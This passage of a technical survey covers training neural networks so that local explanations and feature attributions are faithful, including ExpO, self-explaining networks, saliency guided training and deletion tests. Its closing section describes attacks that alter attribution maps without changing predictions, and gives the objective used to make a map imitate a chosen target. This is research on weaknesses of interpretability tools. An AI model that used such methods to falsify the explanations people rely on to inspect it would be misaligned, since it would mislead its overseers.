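The function 10x has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient is perfectly stable, but it gets by far the larger stability penalty. On MNIST, training with this penalty reduced the stability metric for gradient-based maps from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99%. Some of this improvement may come from smaller gradients, because the metric is a squared distance and falls whenever the gradients shrink, even if their pattern is just as erratic. Plumb and colleagues also judged by eye that the new maps followed the pen strokes better.

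High fidelity over a wide neighbourhood does not make the input gradient stable either. The function x + 0.05 sin(100x) stays within 0.05 of the line x, so a linear fit has a mean squared error of only about 0.001, yet its derivative varies between −4 and 6. A LIME explanation of this function would be accurate and stable, while its gradient would be a poor and unstable summary. Plumb and colleagues use a similar picture to argue for fitting a line to sampled points instead of using the gradient.

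### The one-dimensional version

Fitting a linear function of d features to m points takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations, plus m evaluations of the model. If m is too small, the fit is perfect and the penalty is zero, so m has to grow with d, and the number of operations grows at least as fast as d³. Each training example needs its own fit, and d³ is about 730,000 for 90 features and about 29 billion for the 3,072 colour values of a 32 × 32 image.

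To reduce computation, ExpO-1D-Fidelity chooses one feature at random, varies only that feature, and penalises the error of a straight line fitted to the model's outputs. Fitting the line to m sampled points takes on the order of m operations, and m can be smaller than in the full version. On a dataset of songs with 90 audio features, each training iteration ran about twice as fast as with the full version.

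The price is that the one-dimensional penalty cannot detect some interactions between features. The function x₁x₂ is a straight line along either axis, so its penalty is zero. The full version does detect it. Starting from the point (a, b), steps of u and v give

(a + u)(b + v) = ab + bu + av + uv.

A linear function accounts for everything except uv. If u and v are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the penalty is the mean square of uv, which is σ⁴.

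### The size of the neighbourhood

The same calculation for x² gives a penalty of 2σ⁴. At σ = 0.1 this is 0.0002, and at σ = 0.5 it is 0.125, or 625 times as much. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on a gently curving model when the neighbourhood is small, but can straighten the model over much of the data when the neighbourhood is large.

Plumb and colleagues drew their training neighbourhoods with σ = 0.5 and measured fidelity with σ = 0.1. They had scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, so 0.5 is, as they say, very large. They chose 0.5 because it generally gave the best fidelity on the house-price data.

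Neither value matches the region that the explainer uses. Plumb and colleagues ran LIME with its default neighbourhood, while their other explainer, MAPLE, learns its neighbourhoods from the data with an ensemble of decision trees. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, they left the choice between these neighbourhoods to future work.

Making LIME's neighbourhood smaller does not necessarily solve the problem, even though one might expect any model to be simpler, and so easier to fit, over a smaller region. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *s-LIME*, found that LIME's linear model can degenerate as the width of the neighbourhood approaches zero.

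### Results on tabular data

The main experiments covered seven regression datasets, ranging in size from 392 cars with 7 features to 515,345 songs, and one classification task, predicting deaths in hospital. Plumb and colleagues trained each regression network 20 times and each hospital network 10 times. They chose λ by validation loss, so the results show how much ExpO improved fidelity at values of λ that did not reduce accuracy.

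The table shows mean squared errors on test data for six of the regression tasks, first with ordinary training and then with the full fidelity penalty. The predicted quantities have a variance of 1. The last two columns give the explanation's error in predicting the model's outputs.

| Dataset | Prediction error | LIME's error | MAPLE's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel use | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.018 → 0.0015 |
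| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.31 → 0.24 |
| House prices | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.066 → 0.033 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.18 → 0.14 |
| Red wine | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.013 → 0.0028 |
| Songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | not run |

On the seventh dataset, which is almost exactly linear, the penalty cut the prediction error from 0.001 to 0.000002. On the hospital task, accuracy was 83.0% with ordinary training and 83.4% with ExpO, and LIME's error for the positive class fell from 0.182 to 0.051.

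Plumb and colleagues report smallest improvements of around 25%, although a few in their results are between 18% and 23%. The MAPLE column is the more demanding test, because the penalty does not use MAPLE's neighbourhoods. The explanations of ExpO models are still far from exact. For house prices, an error of 0.057 means LIME is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

LIME's error at the example was almost the same as its average error over the neighbourhood (e.g. 0.040 and 0.041 for the cars). This suggests that LIME had fitted its line over a much wider region than the one used for evaluation, which would also explain why the width of the evaluation neighbourhood made little difference.

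The one-dimensional version usually improved the explanations less. It reduced accuracy on the hospital task to 82.0%, and its prediction error on the communities data was 0.55, compared with 0.49 for ordinary training.

The workshop version adds a theoretical argument that fidelity carries over to new inputs. If the residual in any neighbourhood is at most C, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected residual on new inputs exceeds the average over n examples by no more than

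C √(log(1/δ) / 2n).

With C = 1, n = 392 and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.06, several times LIME's measured error on the car data. The proof also uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires a model chosen independently of the examples, but this model was trained on them. The measurements on test data are much better evidence.

### A test with people

To test whether low fidelity error helps people, Plumb and colleagues used a game based on the house-price models, in which participants had to raise a predicted price into a target range. At each step, participants saw the explanation's estimate of how much each feature would change the price, chose one feature to change by a fixed amount, and received a new prediction and explanation.

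Each participant worked with the ordinary model and the ExpO model side by side, from the same starting point, for five rounds. The order was random. The interface hid the feature names so nobody could rely on what they knew about houses.

Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Plumb and colleagues removed six who had at least one extremely long round, which probably meant they were clicking at random. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001).

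| Which explanations…? | ExpO | Ordinary | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| were more useful for the task | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| better matched what the price did | 26 | 11 | 17 |

Most participants who favoured ExpO wrote that the price changed as the explanation led them to expect, while most who favoured the ordinary model cared about how quickly they reached the target. Plumb and colleagues think that those who favoured the ordinary model benefited from bad explanations, because an unpredictable model's price sometimes jumps into the target range by luck.

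A simple program that chose features using only the numbers in the explanations also needed fewer steps with the ExpO model. But in both comparisons the models differed as well as the explanations, and a smoother model may be easier to steer whatever the explanation. The task also tests exactly what fidelity measures, which is how well an explanation predicts the effect of a small change. It resembles what a rejected loan applicant faces when deciding what to do differently, but it does not test whether people can tell that a model relies on a shortcut.

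Plumb and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpO does not address attacks that manipulate local explanations, and that explanations may still lead people to trust a model more than they should.

### Building the coefficients into the network

Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) introduced in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, produce their own linear explanations. The model has the form

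f(x) = Σᵢ θᵢ(x) hᵢ(x).

The hᵢ are either the raw features or a few concepts that the network learns, such as diagonal strokes in handwritten digits. A second network computes the coefficients θᵢ, which can differ between inputs and serve as the explanation.

Without a further constraint, these coefficients can mislead. With h(x) = x and θ(x) = x, the model is x². At x = 1 its coefficient is 1, but its slope is 2, so the explanation understates the effect of a small change by half. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add the penalty

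λ ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖,

where Jₕ is the matrix of derivatives of h. With raw features, this is the distance between the model's gradient and its coefficients. In the example it is |2x − x|, or 1 at x = 1.

The penalty makes the coefficients agree with the local derivative. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also intend it to keep the coefficients stable, but it does not guarantee this. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) has coefficients (1, 0) when x₁ is smaller and (0, 1) when x₂ is smaller. These equal the gradient in both regions, so the penalty is zero, yet they switch abruptly when x₁ passes x₂. The same can happen in any ReLU network without bias terms, since its output is exactly the input times the gradient.

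The penalty improved stability. For each input, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the nearby input whose explanation differed most, relative to the distance between the two inputs. Their networks were consistently more stable than LIME and the other methods they tried. They could search with gradients for their own networks but were limited to 40 trials for LIME. That weaker search finds less instability, so the real gap may be larger.

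The penalty's effect on accuracy is disputed. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report 99.11% on MNIST without the penalty and 98.7% with the heaviest penalty they used, and a light penalty raised accuracy on some tasks. The workshop version of the ExpO paper reports roughly 97% for self-explaining networks on the same data.

Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with a self-explaining network on a breast-cancer dataset. An ExpO model tuned for accuracy made considerably fewer mistakes than the self-explaining network, but LIME explained the ExpO model less well. When they raised λ until the two models were about equally accurate, LIME's error was 0.0035 for ExpO and 0.013 for the self-explaining network.

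That comparison is unfair to the self-explaining network, because it supplies its own explanations. Those explanations, the network's own coefficients, had a fidelity error of only 0.000031. Plumb and colleagues call them generally comparable to LIME's explanations of the heavily penalised ExpO model, but the network's were about 100 times better on fidelity and about 90 times worse on stability.

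### Witnesses for molecules and time series

Some predictions are better explained by a simple function that is not linear in the raw input. For a molecule, a chemist might prefer a short decision tree that tests for certain substructures. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling*, and Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, therefore allow any family of simple functions. They describe training as a cooperative game between a predictor, which can be any neural network, and a witness, which is a separate simple function for each neighbourhood. Training fits the witness to the predictor's outputs and penalises the predictor for differing from the witness.

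Their neighbourhoods consist of real data: similar molecules, or the moments just before and after a given point in a time series. In the symmetric form of the game, the predictor pays for disagreement at every point in the neighbourhood, as in ExpO. In the asymmetric form, it pays only at the centre. With squared errors and an unrestricted predictor, the asymmetric game settles where

f(x) = (y + λ ĝ(x)) / (1 + λ),

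with y as the label and ĝ(x) as the witness's value. At λ = 1 the prediction is halfway between the two, and at λ = 9 it is 90% witness.

Lee and colleagues also work out how large a neighbourhood must be to constrain the model. A linear witness with d coefficients and no constant term can match any outputs on d points, so the neighbourhood needs at least d + 1. For decision trees of depth k, the minimum is 2ᵏ + 1.

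They tested decision-tree witnesses on 7,831 molecules labelled for 12 kinds of toxicity. They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, and agreement between the tree and the network by a similar score for how often both ranked two molecules in the same order.

| Training | Accuracy | Agreement within neighbourhoods | Agreement across test molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.815 | 0.735 | 0.922 |
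| Symmetric game | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.967 |
| Hard limit on disagreement | 0.744 | 0.764 | 0.959 |

The game improved both accuracy and agreement. Enforcing a strict limit in every neighbourhood added very little local agreement and seriously reduced accuracy. The trees also became more informative. In one example, the tree for the ordinary network split off a single molecule at each step, while the tree for the penalised network divided the molecules into more general groups.

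The trade-off is clearer for vibration measurements from machine bearings, because Lee and colleagues varied λ over a wide range. The witnesses here are linear functions of the two most recent measurements.

| λ | Prediction error (× 100) | Disagreement with witness (× 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.136 | 4.197 |
| 0.1 | 8.057 | 4.178 |
| 1 | 8.309 | 3.431 |
| 10 | 9.284 | 1.127 |
| Purely linear model | 9.832 | 0 |

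A very light penalty improved prediction slightly but hardly affected disagreement. Reducing disagreement by 73% raised the prediction error by 14%, bringing it most of the way to the error of a purely linear model. Some of the nonlinearity that the penalty removed was evidently useful.

### Linearity for robustness

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, proposed a related penalty for a different purpose: to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. The usual defence trains the model on such images, but finding them takes many gradient steps. With too few steps, training can produce a model whose loss is so highly nonlinear near each image that gradient-based searches miss adversarial examples that still exist.

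Qin and colleagues therefore penalise the largest gap between the loss ℓ and its tangent within a small region:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, where no pixel changes by more than ε.

They add a second term, the size of δᵀ∇ℓ(x) at the worst δ, because a loss can be perfectly linear and still rise steeply. Together the two terms bound how much any allowed δ can change the loss.

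The tangent also differs from ExpO's fitted line. For x² near x = 1, the tangent is 2x − 1, which is off by 0.25 at a distance of 0.5. The fitted line is off by at most 0.17 at the three sampled points.

On ImageNet, their network classified 47% of images correctly under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 4 units out of 255, and it trained five times as fast as with the usual defence. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy under the strongest attack was 52.8%, compared with 49.8% for that defence on the same architecture.

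The penalty is computed from gradients without fitting a linear model, so it can handle full-sized images. However, Qin and colleagues did not test attributions, and a linear loss does not imply that a linear explanation of the model's output will fit. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so p changes exponentially when the loss changes linearly. The second term also favours a flat loss, which ExpO's fidelity penalty does not require.

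### Later tests, including images

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2023), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, adapted ExpO to images by dividing each image into 64 squares. This gives the explanation 64 features instead of thousands, so fitting it takes little computation. They hid random squares in 200 copies of each image, fitted a LIME explanation to the model's outputs for those copies, and penalised its residual.

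They used the adapted penalty to fine-tune ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, two sets of photographs. It did not improve the explanations' faithfulness on their two tests. One test reveals the squares or pixels that an explanation ranks highest, the other hides them, and both record the model's confidence. In a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images explained with Grad-CAM, the scores on both tests improved for 38.7% of images after fine-tuning with the penalty and for 34.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. With Yoshikawa and Iwata's own method, which trains directly on these scores, the figure was 57.8%.

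The comparison favours their method, since they also used the scores to choose the settings for every method. But ExpO did no better on a separate test that neither method had optimised. This test checks whether the attributions of four randomly hidden squares predict the fall in confidence. ExpO may have done no better because a model can get a small residual by responding weakly to the hidden squares. For example, a model that gives the same output for every input has a residual of zero.

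Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024), in *Improving Decision Sparsity*, compared ExpO with their own algorithms on tabular data. They aim to explain a decision with as few features as possible, such as the single entry in a loan application that would have to change for the applicant to be accepted. They found ExpO slower and its explanations less sparse. ExpO can make explanations sparser, although it does not optimise for sparsity directly. In one house-price example, it reduced the number of nonzero coefficients after rounding from 11 to 7.

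### What a simpler model may lose

Like any attribution penalty, ExpO can change which features a model relies on. On the wine data, the ExpO model gave more weight to volatile acidity and less to sulphates than the ordinary model did, although nobody had specified that change. A developer therefore cannot learn how an existing model works by studying an ExpO model trained on the same data.

The penalty also discourages interactions between features, including real ones. Suppose the true target is x₁x₂, where the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is c·x₁x₂. The prediction loss is (1 − c)² and the fidelity penalty is λc²σ⁴, so the best value of c is 1/(1 + λσ⁴). With σ = 0.5 and λ = 1, this is 0.94. The model therefore keeps almost all of an interaction that develops gradually over the whole dataset. A sharper interaction, such as a risk that appears only when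 two measurements both cross a threshold, is less linear within a single neighbourhood and incurs a larger penalty. If it affects few patients, it also adds little to the average prediction loss, so the model might lose it without a noticeable drop in validation accuracy.

In Plumb and colleagues' wine examples, the ExpO model's coefficient for alcohol was 0.30 for all five wines, and its coefficient for sulphates stayed between 0.16 and 0.18. Around these wines, the network had become almost a single linear function. Its average prediction error was no higher than before, so most of the discarded detail was probably noise.

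The ordinary model's coefficient for sulphates was between 0.30 and 0.38 for four of the wines but only 0.13 for the fifth, whose sulphate level was 5.6 standard deviations above average. Extra sulphates may matter less when a wine already has a lot of them. The low coefficient could also be an error, since LIME fitted the ordinary model poorly at that point. The ExpO model's explanation for the fifth wine is much more accurate, but it doesn't help us decide between these possibilities, because that model treats sulphates in nearly the same way for all five wines.

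## Training models so that deleting features is a fair test

A local linear explanation describes how a model responds to small changes in its input, but the usual tests of faithfulness make a large change by deleting the top-ranked features. Ordinary training seldom includes inputs with parts missing, so several training methods now add them.

### Deletion tests and the missing-input problem

Two scores are standard for text. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class on the full input x, and let R be the set of highest-ranked words. Then

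comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone).

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive. The probability drops to 0.3 without the top five words and to 0.85 with only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.6, and sufficiency is the second, 0.05. A faithful attribution should score high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Researchers usually average both over several sizes of R. The deletion and insertion tests that Yoshikawa and Iwata used are the equivalent for images.

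When a feature is deleted, something has to replace it, such as black pixels or a special mask token. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give an extreme example of how this can go wrong. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. Every altered input is the same lone mask token, which never occurred in training. The model's output for that input depends largely on the random initial weights and the training settings, and so does every attribution computed from that output.

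They also deleted the same randomly chosen words in five ways. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, filling the gaps with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens did. Because the deleted words were the same, the filler caused the difference.

Researchers differ on why this matters. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when accuracy falls after features are deleted, the cause might be the unfamiliar input instead of the lost information. Hase and colleagues reply that, for one trained model, deleting the features plainly did change the output. They think the problem is that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data, while the model's response to unfamiliar inputs largely reflects other things.

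Hooker and colleagues' solution was to retrain the model on inputs with the top features deleted. But this tests a new model, which may learn to use other features. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, deleted pixels from MNIST images, where the background is black and so black is a familiar way to show that a pixel is absent. Filling the deleted pixels with the average pixel value gave different accuracy curves from filling them with black, whether or not they retrained the network.

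### Saliency guided training

Ismail and colleagues' own method masks the features that seem least important. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It ranks the features of each input X by the gradient of the output.
2. It makes a copy X̃ in which the lowest-ranked features have new values. For images it masks half the features and fills them with random values. For text it masks 60% to 80% of the words and puts the preceding high-ranked word in place of each.
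3. It runs the model on both versions and minimises L(f(X), y) + λ D(f(X) ‖ f(X̃)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when the two sets of class probabilities P and Q are the same. Ismail and colleagues set λ to 1 in every experiment.

A two-class model shows why this shrinks small gradients. Suppose the log-odds depend on a masked feature with weight w, and masking changes the feature by d. The log-odds then change by wd, and for small changes the divergence is about ½p(1 − p)(wd)², where p is the predicted probability of one class. Minimising the divergence therefore shrinks w, while the weights of high-ranked features are not penalised. Training does not have to differentiate the ranking, so it avoids double backpropagation.

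The method makes the attribution and the model agree by changing the model. In the wolf example, a photograph with a snow value of 0.3 and a muzzle length of 0.4 has gradients of 2 for snow and 0.5 for muzzle length. Masking half the features removes muzzle length, which has the smaller gradient, and the program learns to ignore it. The gradients then describe the model better, but the model depends even more on snow.

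On MNIST, Ismail and colleagues deleted pixels from the highest-ranked down and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area is better. The area was 3,360 with ordinary training, 1,818 with guided training, and 2,259 when an ordinary network was fine-tuned with the guided method. Test accuracy hardly changed with guided training, going from 99.4% to 99.3% on MNIST and from 92.0% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10. However, accuracy can fall faster because a network relies on fewer pixels, so the areas don't show how much the ranking improved.

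Guided training doubles the memory needed. On CIFAR-10, an epoch took 75 seconds instead of 24, so training would take roughly 155 minutes instead of 47.

The results for text, using plain gradients as the attribution, were mixed:

| Dataset | Score | Ordinary | Guided | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
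| FEVER (checking claims) | Comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | Sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | Sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

Both scores improved clearly on the film reviews. On the other two datasets, even after guided training, keeping random words preserved the prediction better than keeping the top-ranked ones. Ismail and colleagues suspect that cutting a text to so few words itself disturbs the model, which is the missing-input problem again.

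A later comparison, in *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), was less favourable to saliency guided training. In ResNet-18 networks trained on eight sets of photographs, it gave worse comprehensiveness than ordinary training on five sets and worse sufficiency on five. Hong, Chen and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method, and they explained the networks with Grad-CAM, which Ismail and colleagues had not used. The results still suggest that the benefit does not carry over to every attribution method.

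### Random deletion during training

Hase and colleagues prepare the model for deletion tests by training it on texts with randomly deleted words. They double each training batch by adding a copy of every text that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words, with the original label. They don't use attributions to choose the words because each explanation would take hundreds or thousands of model evaluations, too many to compute during training.

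Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tune RoBERTa in a similar way. They leave half of each batch intact. In the other half, they mask a random share of each text's words, between 0% and 100%.

A model trained with random masks and a cross-entropy loss does best by outputting the probability of the label given the words it can see. The effect of deleting a word is then the change in that probability when the word is hidden. With every word hidden, the model should predict the most common class. Madsen and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always predicting that class, while their own models matched it.

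Models trained this way lose little accuracy on complete texts. Hase and colleagues report an average loss of 0.7 points over six datasets, and Madsen and colleagues report no loss over 16, although training took about twice as many epochs. Some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed to converge on artificial reading tasks.

When words were deleted, Hase and colleagues' models were up to 22.9 points more accurate than ordinary ones, and the choice of filler no longer made much difference. But the researchers trained a separate model for each filler, so this doesn't show that training with one filler prepares a model for another.

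Both methods guarantee that the model has seen random deletions, but not that it has seen the deletions an attribution would choose. If a 20-word sentence contains five words that express sentiment, a good attribution would hide exactly those five, yet a mask that hides ten random words covers all five only 1.6% of the time. Madsen and colleagues therefore test for unfamiliar inputs by comparing the network's internal activations on texts masked by each attribution with its activations on randomly masked texts. After their fine-tuning, the statistical test rarely found a difference, but that does not prove the inputs were familiar.

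They then measured faithfulness by masking the top-ranked words, recomputing the attribution and masking more, until every word was masked. Recomputing matters because a word can become important once another word with the same meaning is masked. The score is the area between the resulting performance curve and the curve for random masking, in percent. A higher score is better, and a negative score means the attribution did worse than random masking.

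| Attribution | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (artificial reading task) |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |

Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records the change in output. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that gives the best score, so its high scores are expected. Signed attributions also have an advantage, because deleting only the words that support a label can push the model to the opposite label.

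Madsen and colleagues believe that their fine-tuning makes the attributions themselves more faithful, but they could not test this directly because the comparison would need scores for an ordinary model, and they consider the test invalid for such a model.

### Choosing what to delete

Random deletion treats all features alike. Other methods choose which features to delete, and this choice affects what the model comes to rely on.

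Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) argue in *Discriminative Feature Attributions* that attributions are unfaithful because models' predictions change when distractors, features unimportant for the task, are erased. Their method, Distractor Erasure Tuning (DiET), adapts an existing model to be robust to this erasure. If the tuning succeeds, the remaining features are by design enough for the prediction, but they may not be the ones a person would want the model to use. For example, if snow perfectly separates wolves from huskies in the data, it is a discriminative feature, and a model robust to distractor erasure could still rely on it.

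Hong and colleagues' method, ALIGN, trains a second network to choose the regions. This masker, M, outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and its main loss is

(f(x ⊙ M) − f(x ⊙ (1 − M)) − 1)²,

where f is the classifier's probability for the correct class. The loss is lowest when the classifier is certain of the correct class from the selected region alone and gives it no probability from the rest. Two further terms keep the mask small and smooth. In alternate steps, the classifier learns to predict the label and to make its Grad-CAM heatmap match the mask.

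The classifier's own losses never use images with a region removed, so the masker learns from the classifier's responses to unfamiliar inputs. The final deletion tests depend on this kind of response too. The heatmaps are not guaranteed to be faithful. ALIGN had the best comprehensiveness on four of the eight photograph datasets and the best sufficiency on three.

ALIGN also had the highest accuracy on six of the eight. To test accuracy on new kinds of images, Hong and colleagues trained models on one dataset and evaluated them on another from the same collection. ALIGN was the most accurate of five methods in 8 of 12 pairings of everyday photographs, but in only 1 of 12 pairings of wildlife-camera images from different locations.

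Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete the most important regions of an image and train the model to classify it without them in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*. A swan is recognisable from its head, neck or wings, but a model may depend on the head alone. Their method, subset-selected counterfactual augmentation, picks a competing class at random from the most likely wrong answers. It then selects regions one by one, choosing those whose removal most favours the competing class but that still support the correct class when shown alone. After checking that the image keeps its meaning, it fills the deleted regions with a mixture of blurred, low-frequency and average colours. The model trains on the altered image with the original label.

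Chen and colleagues report that accuracy with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, rose by 5.70% on ImageNet and 18.04% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the same objects. Higher accuracy doesn't establish that the trained model's attributions are faithful.

Success on this training objective should lower comprehensiveness. If the model can recognise the swan without its head, deleting the head changes little, even when an attribution correctly ranks the head first. Saliency guided training tends to raise comprehensiveness, because it concentrates the model's dependence on the top-ranked features. Two models may therefore differ in comprehensiveness because one relies on a wider spread of features, rather than because its attributions are less faithful.

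### A language model trained with missing words

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build deletion into training from the start. Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore randomly masked tokens. It therefore learns to treat a mask token as a position that holds no information, and they use this token as the reference for integrated gradients.

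During masked training, each position holds either a mask or a real token, never the blends of the two at which integrated gradients evaluates the slope. The model is therefore trained on only the two ends of the path from mask to token, although the paper describes the whole path as consisting of states the model was trained on. Masked training makes it fair to delete a word and observe the change, but it doesn't guarantee that integrated gradients will predict that change.

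Steerling-8B offers a firmer guarantee for concepts, such as a topic or a tone. Just before the output, the model splits its internal state into known concepts, which have labels, unknown concepts, which do not, and a remainder. The final layer is linear, so the score for each possible next token is exactly the sum of the three contributions:

score = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder.

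Researchers have to measure how informative this sum is. The paper tracks four measures as models grow, one of which is the share of the score's total magnitude that comes from known and unknown concepts together. If known concepts contributed 1.0, unknown concepts 3.9 and the remainder 0.1, this share would be 98%, although known concepts supplied only a fifth of the score. The other three measures also concern concepts, and none of the four tests the attributions to input words.

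All four measures improved with more computation. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### When a pass is informative

Saliency guided training penalises a model when removing low-ranked words changes its output. The model will therefore probably do well on sufficiency, a deletion test that measures the same kind of change. The improvement in its sufficiency score from 0.042 to 0.013 on film reviews shows little more than that the training worked.

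The objection is weaker against random deletion, which does not favour any attribution method. After Hase and colleagues trained models this way, many of the scores got worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, they tried up to 1,000 random sets of words for each text and kept the best. The comprehensiveness of these sets was 55.8 points for ordinary models and 31.6 for the retrained ones. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar inputs easily push an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1, so a search soon finds words that look decisive. So some of the ordinary models' high scores were artefacts of the test.

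Attributions can also fail the test on a model trained for it. On SST-2, input times gradient did worse than random on the same models for which leave-one-out scored 51.6. Because the models were the same, the comparison is evidence about the attributions, though it somewhat favours leave-one-out, which uses the same masks as the test.

Training with random deletion can also cause a deletion test to miss a feature the model relies on. Suppose that snow and a long muzzle always occur together, and that a model uses only the snow when given a whole photograph. Training with masks teaches it to use whichever feature is visible. Deleting the snow then changes nothing, because the model switches to the muzzle, and the test makes the snow look unimportant. Replacing the snow with grass, a method of removal not used in training, would reveal the dependence, because the photograph would still be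 complete and the model would not switch.

Ismail and colleagues' MNIST test is partly independent of their training method. Training replaced the lowest-ranked pixels with random values, while the test replaced the highest-ranked ones with black. The improvement also appeared with attribution methods that training had not used, including integrated gradients.

Hong and colleagues tried their masks on classifiers that had not been trained with the masker. They disturbed everything outside the mask in photographs from one dataset. An ordinary network was 85.9% accurate with ALIGN's masks and 80.0% with masks from a general-purpose segmentation model. This is good evidence that the masks cover useful parts of the image, but it doesn't test the faithfulness of ALIGN's heatmaps.

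If the informative features are known in advance, attributions can be tested without relying on the model's response to deletion. Ismail and colleagues made ten artificial time-series datasets in which only certain positions carried information about the class. They then measured precision, which is high when the top-ranked positions are informative. The table gives the average precision of integrated gradients minus that of a random ranking.

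| Network | Ordinary training | Guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.233 | 0.291 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) with attention to its inputs | 0.188 | 0.245 |
| Plain LSTM | −0.083 | −0.024 |
| Transformer | 0.061 | 0.044 |

Every network classified at least 99% of the test examples correctly, so differences in accuracy cannot explain these results. The gains for the convolutional network and the LSTM with attention are good evidence that guided training can improve attributions. But the plain LSTM's attributions remained worse than random, and for transformers, precision fell with five of the six attribution methods that Ismail and colleagues tried.

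## Why attributions are unstable, and how smoothing the model helps

Deletion tests make large changes to the input, but attributions can also fail under changes too small to see. Such a change can alter the attribution while the output stays the same. Ordinary noise can cause this, and an attacker can search for changes that do it reliably.

### Attacks on attributions

An attribution attack is a small input change that alters the attribution but not the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou introduced such attacks on image classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* (2019). Their attacks lower the importance of the top-ranked pixels, move the attribution map's centre of mass, or shift importance to a region the attacker picks.

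Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map imitate any picture they chose. Starting from an image x, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖Φ(x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²,

where Φ is the attribution, t is the target map and f is the vector of class outputs. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the attribution map of a photograph of a cat. They attacked six attribution methods on VGG16, using 100 ImageNet photographs for each. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

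Researchers usually measure the damage in two ways. Top-k intersection is the share of the k highest-ranked features that are still among the top k after the attack. Kendall's rank correlation compares the two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Suppose an attack changes the attributions of four features from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4). One of the top two features stays in the top two, so the top-2 intersection is 50%. Only one of the six pairs of features keeps its order, so Kendall's τ is (1 − 5)/6, or about −0.67. Some papers instead use Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranks directly.

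### Curvature as the cause

For a small change d in the input, the input gradient becomes approximately

∇f(x + d) ≈ ∇f(x) + Hd,

where H is the input Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient therefore shifts by about Hd. If the norm of the Hessian is at most H* everywhere between the two inputs, the shift is at most H*‖d‖.

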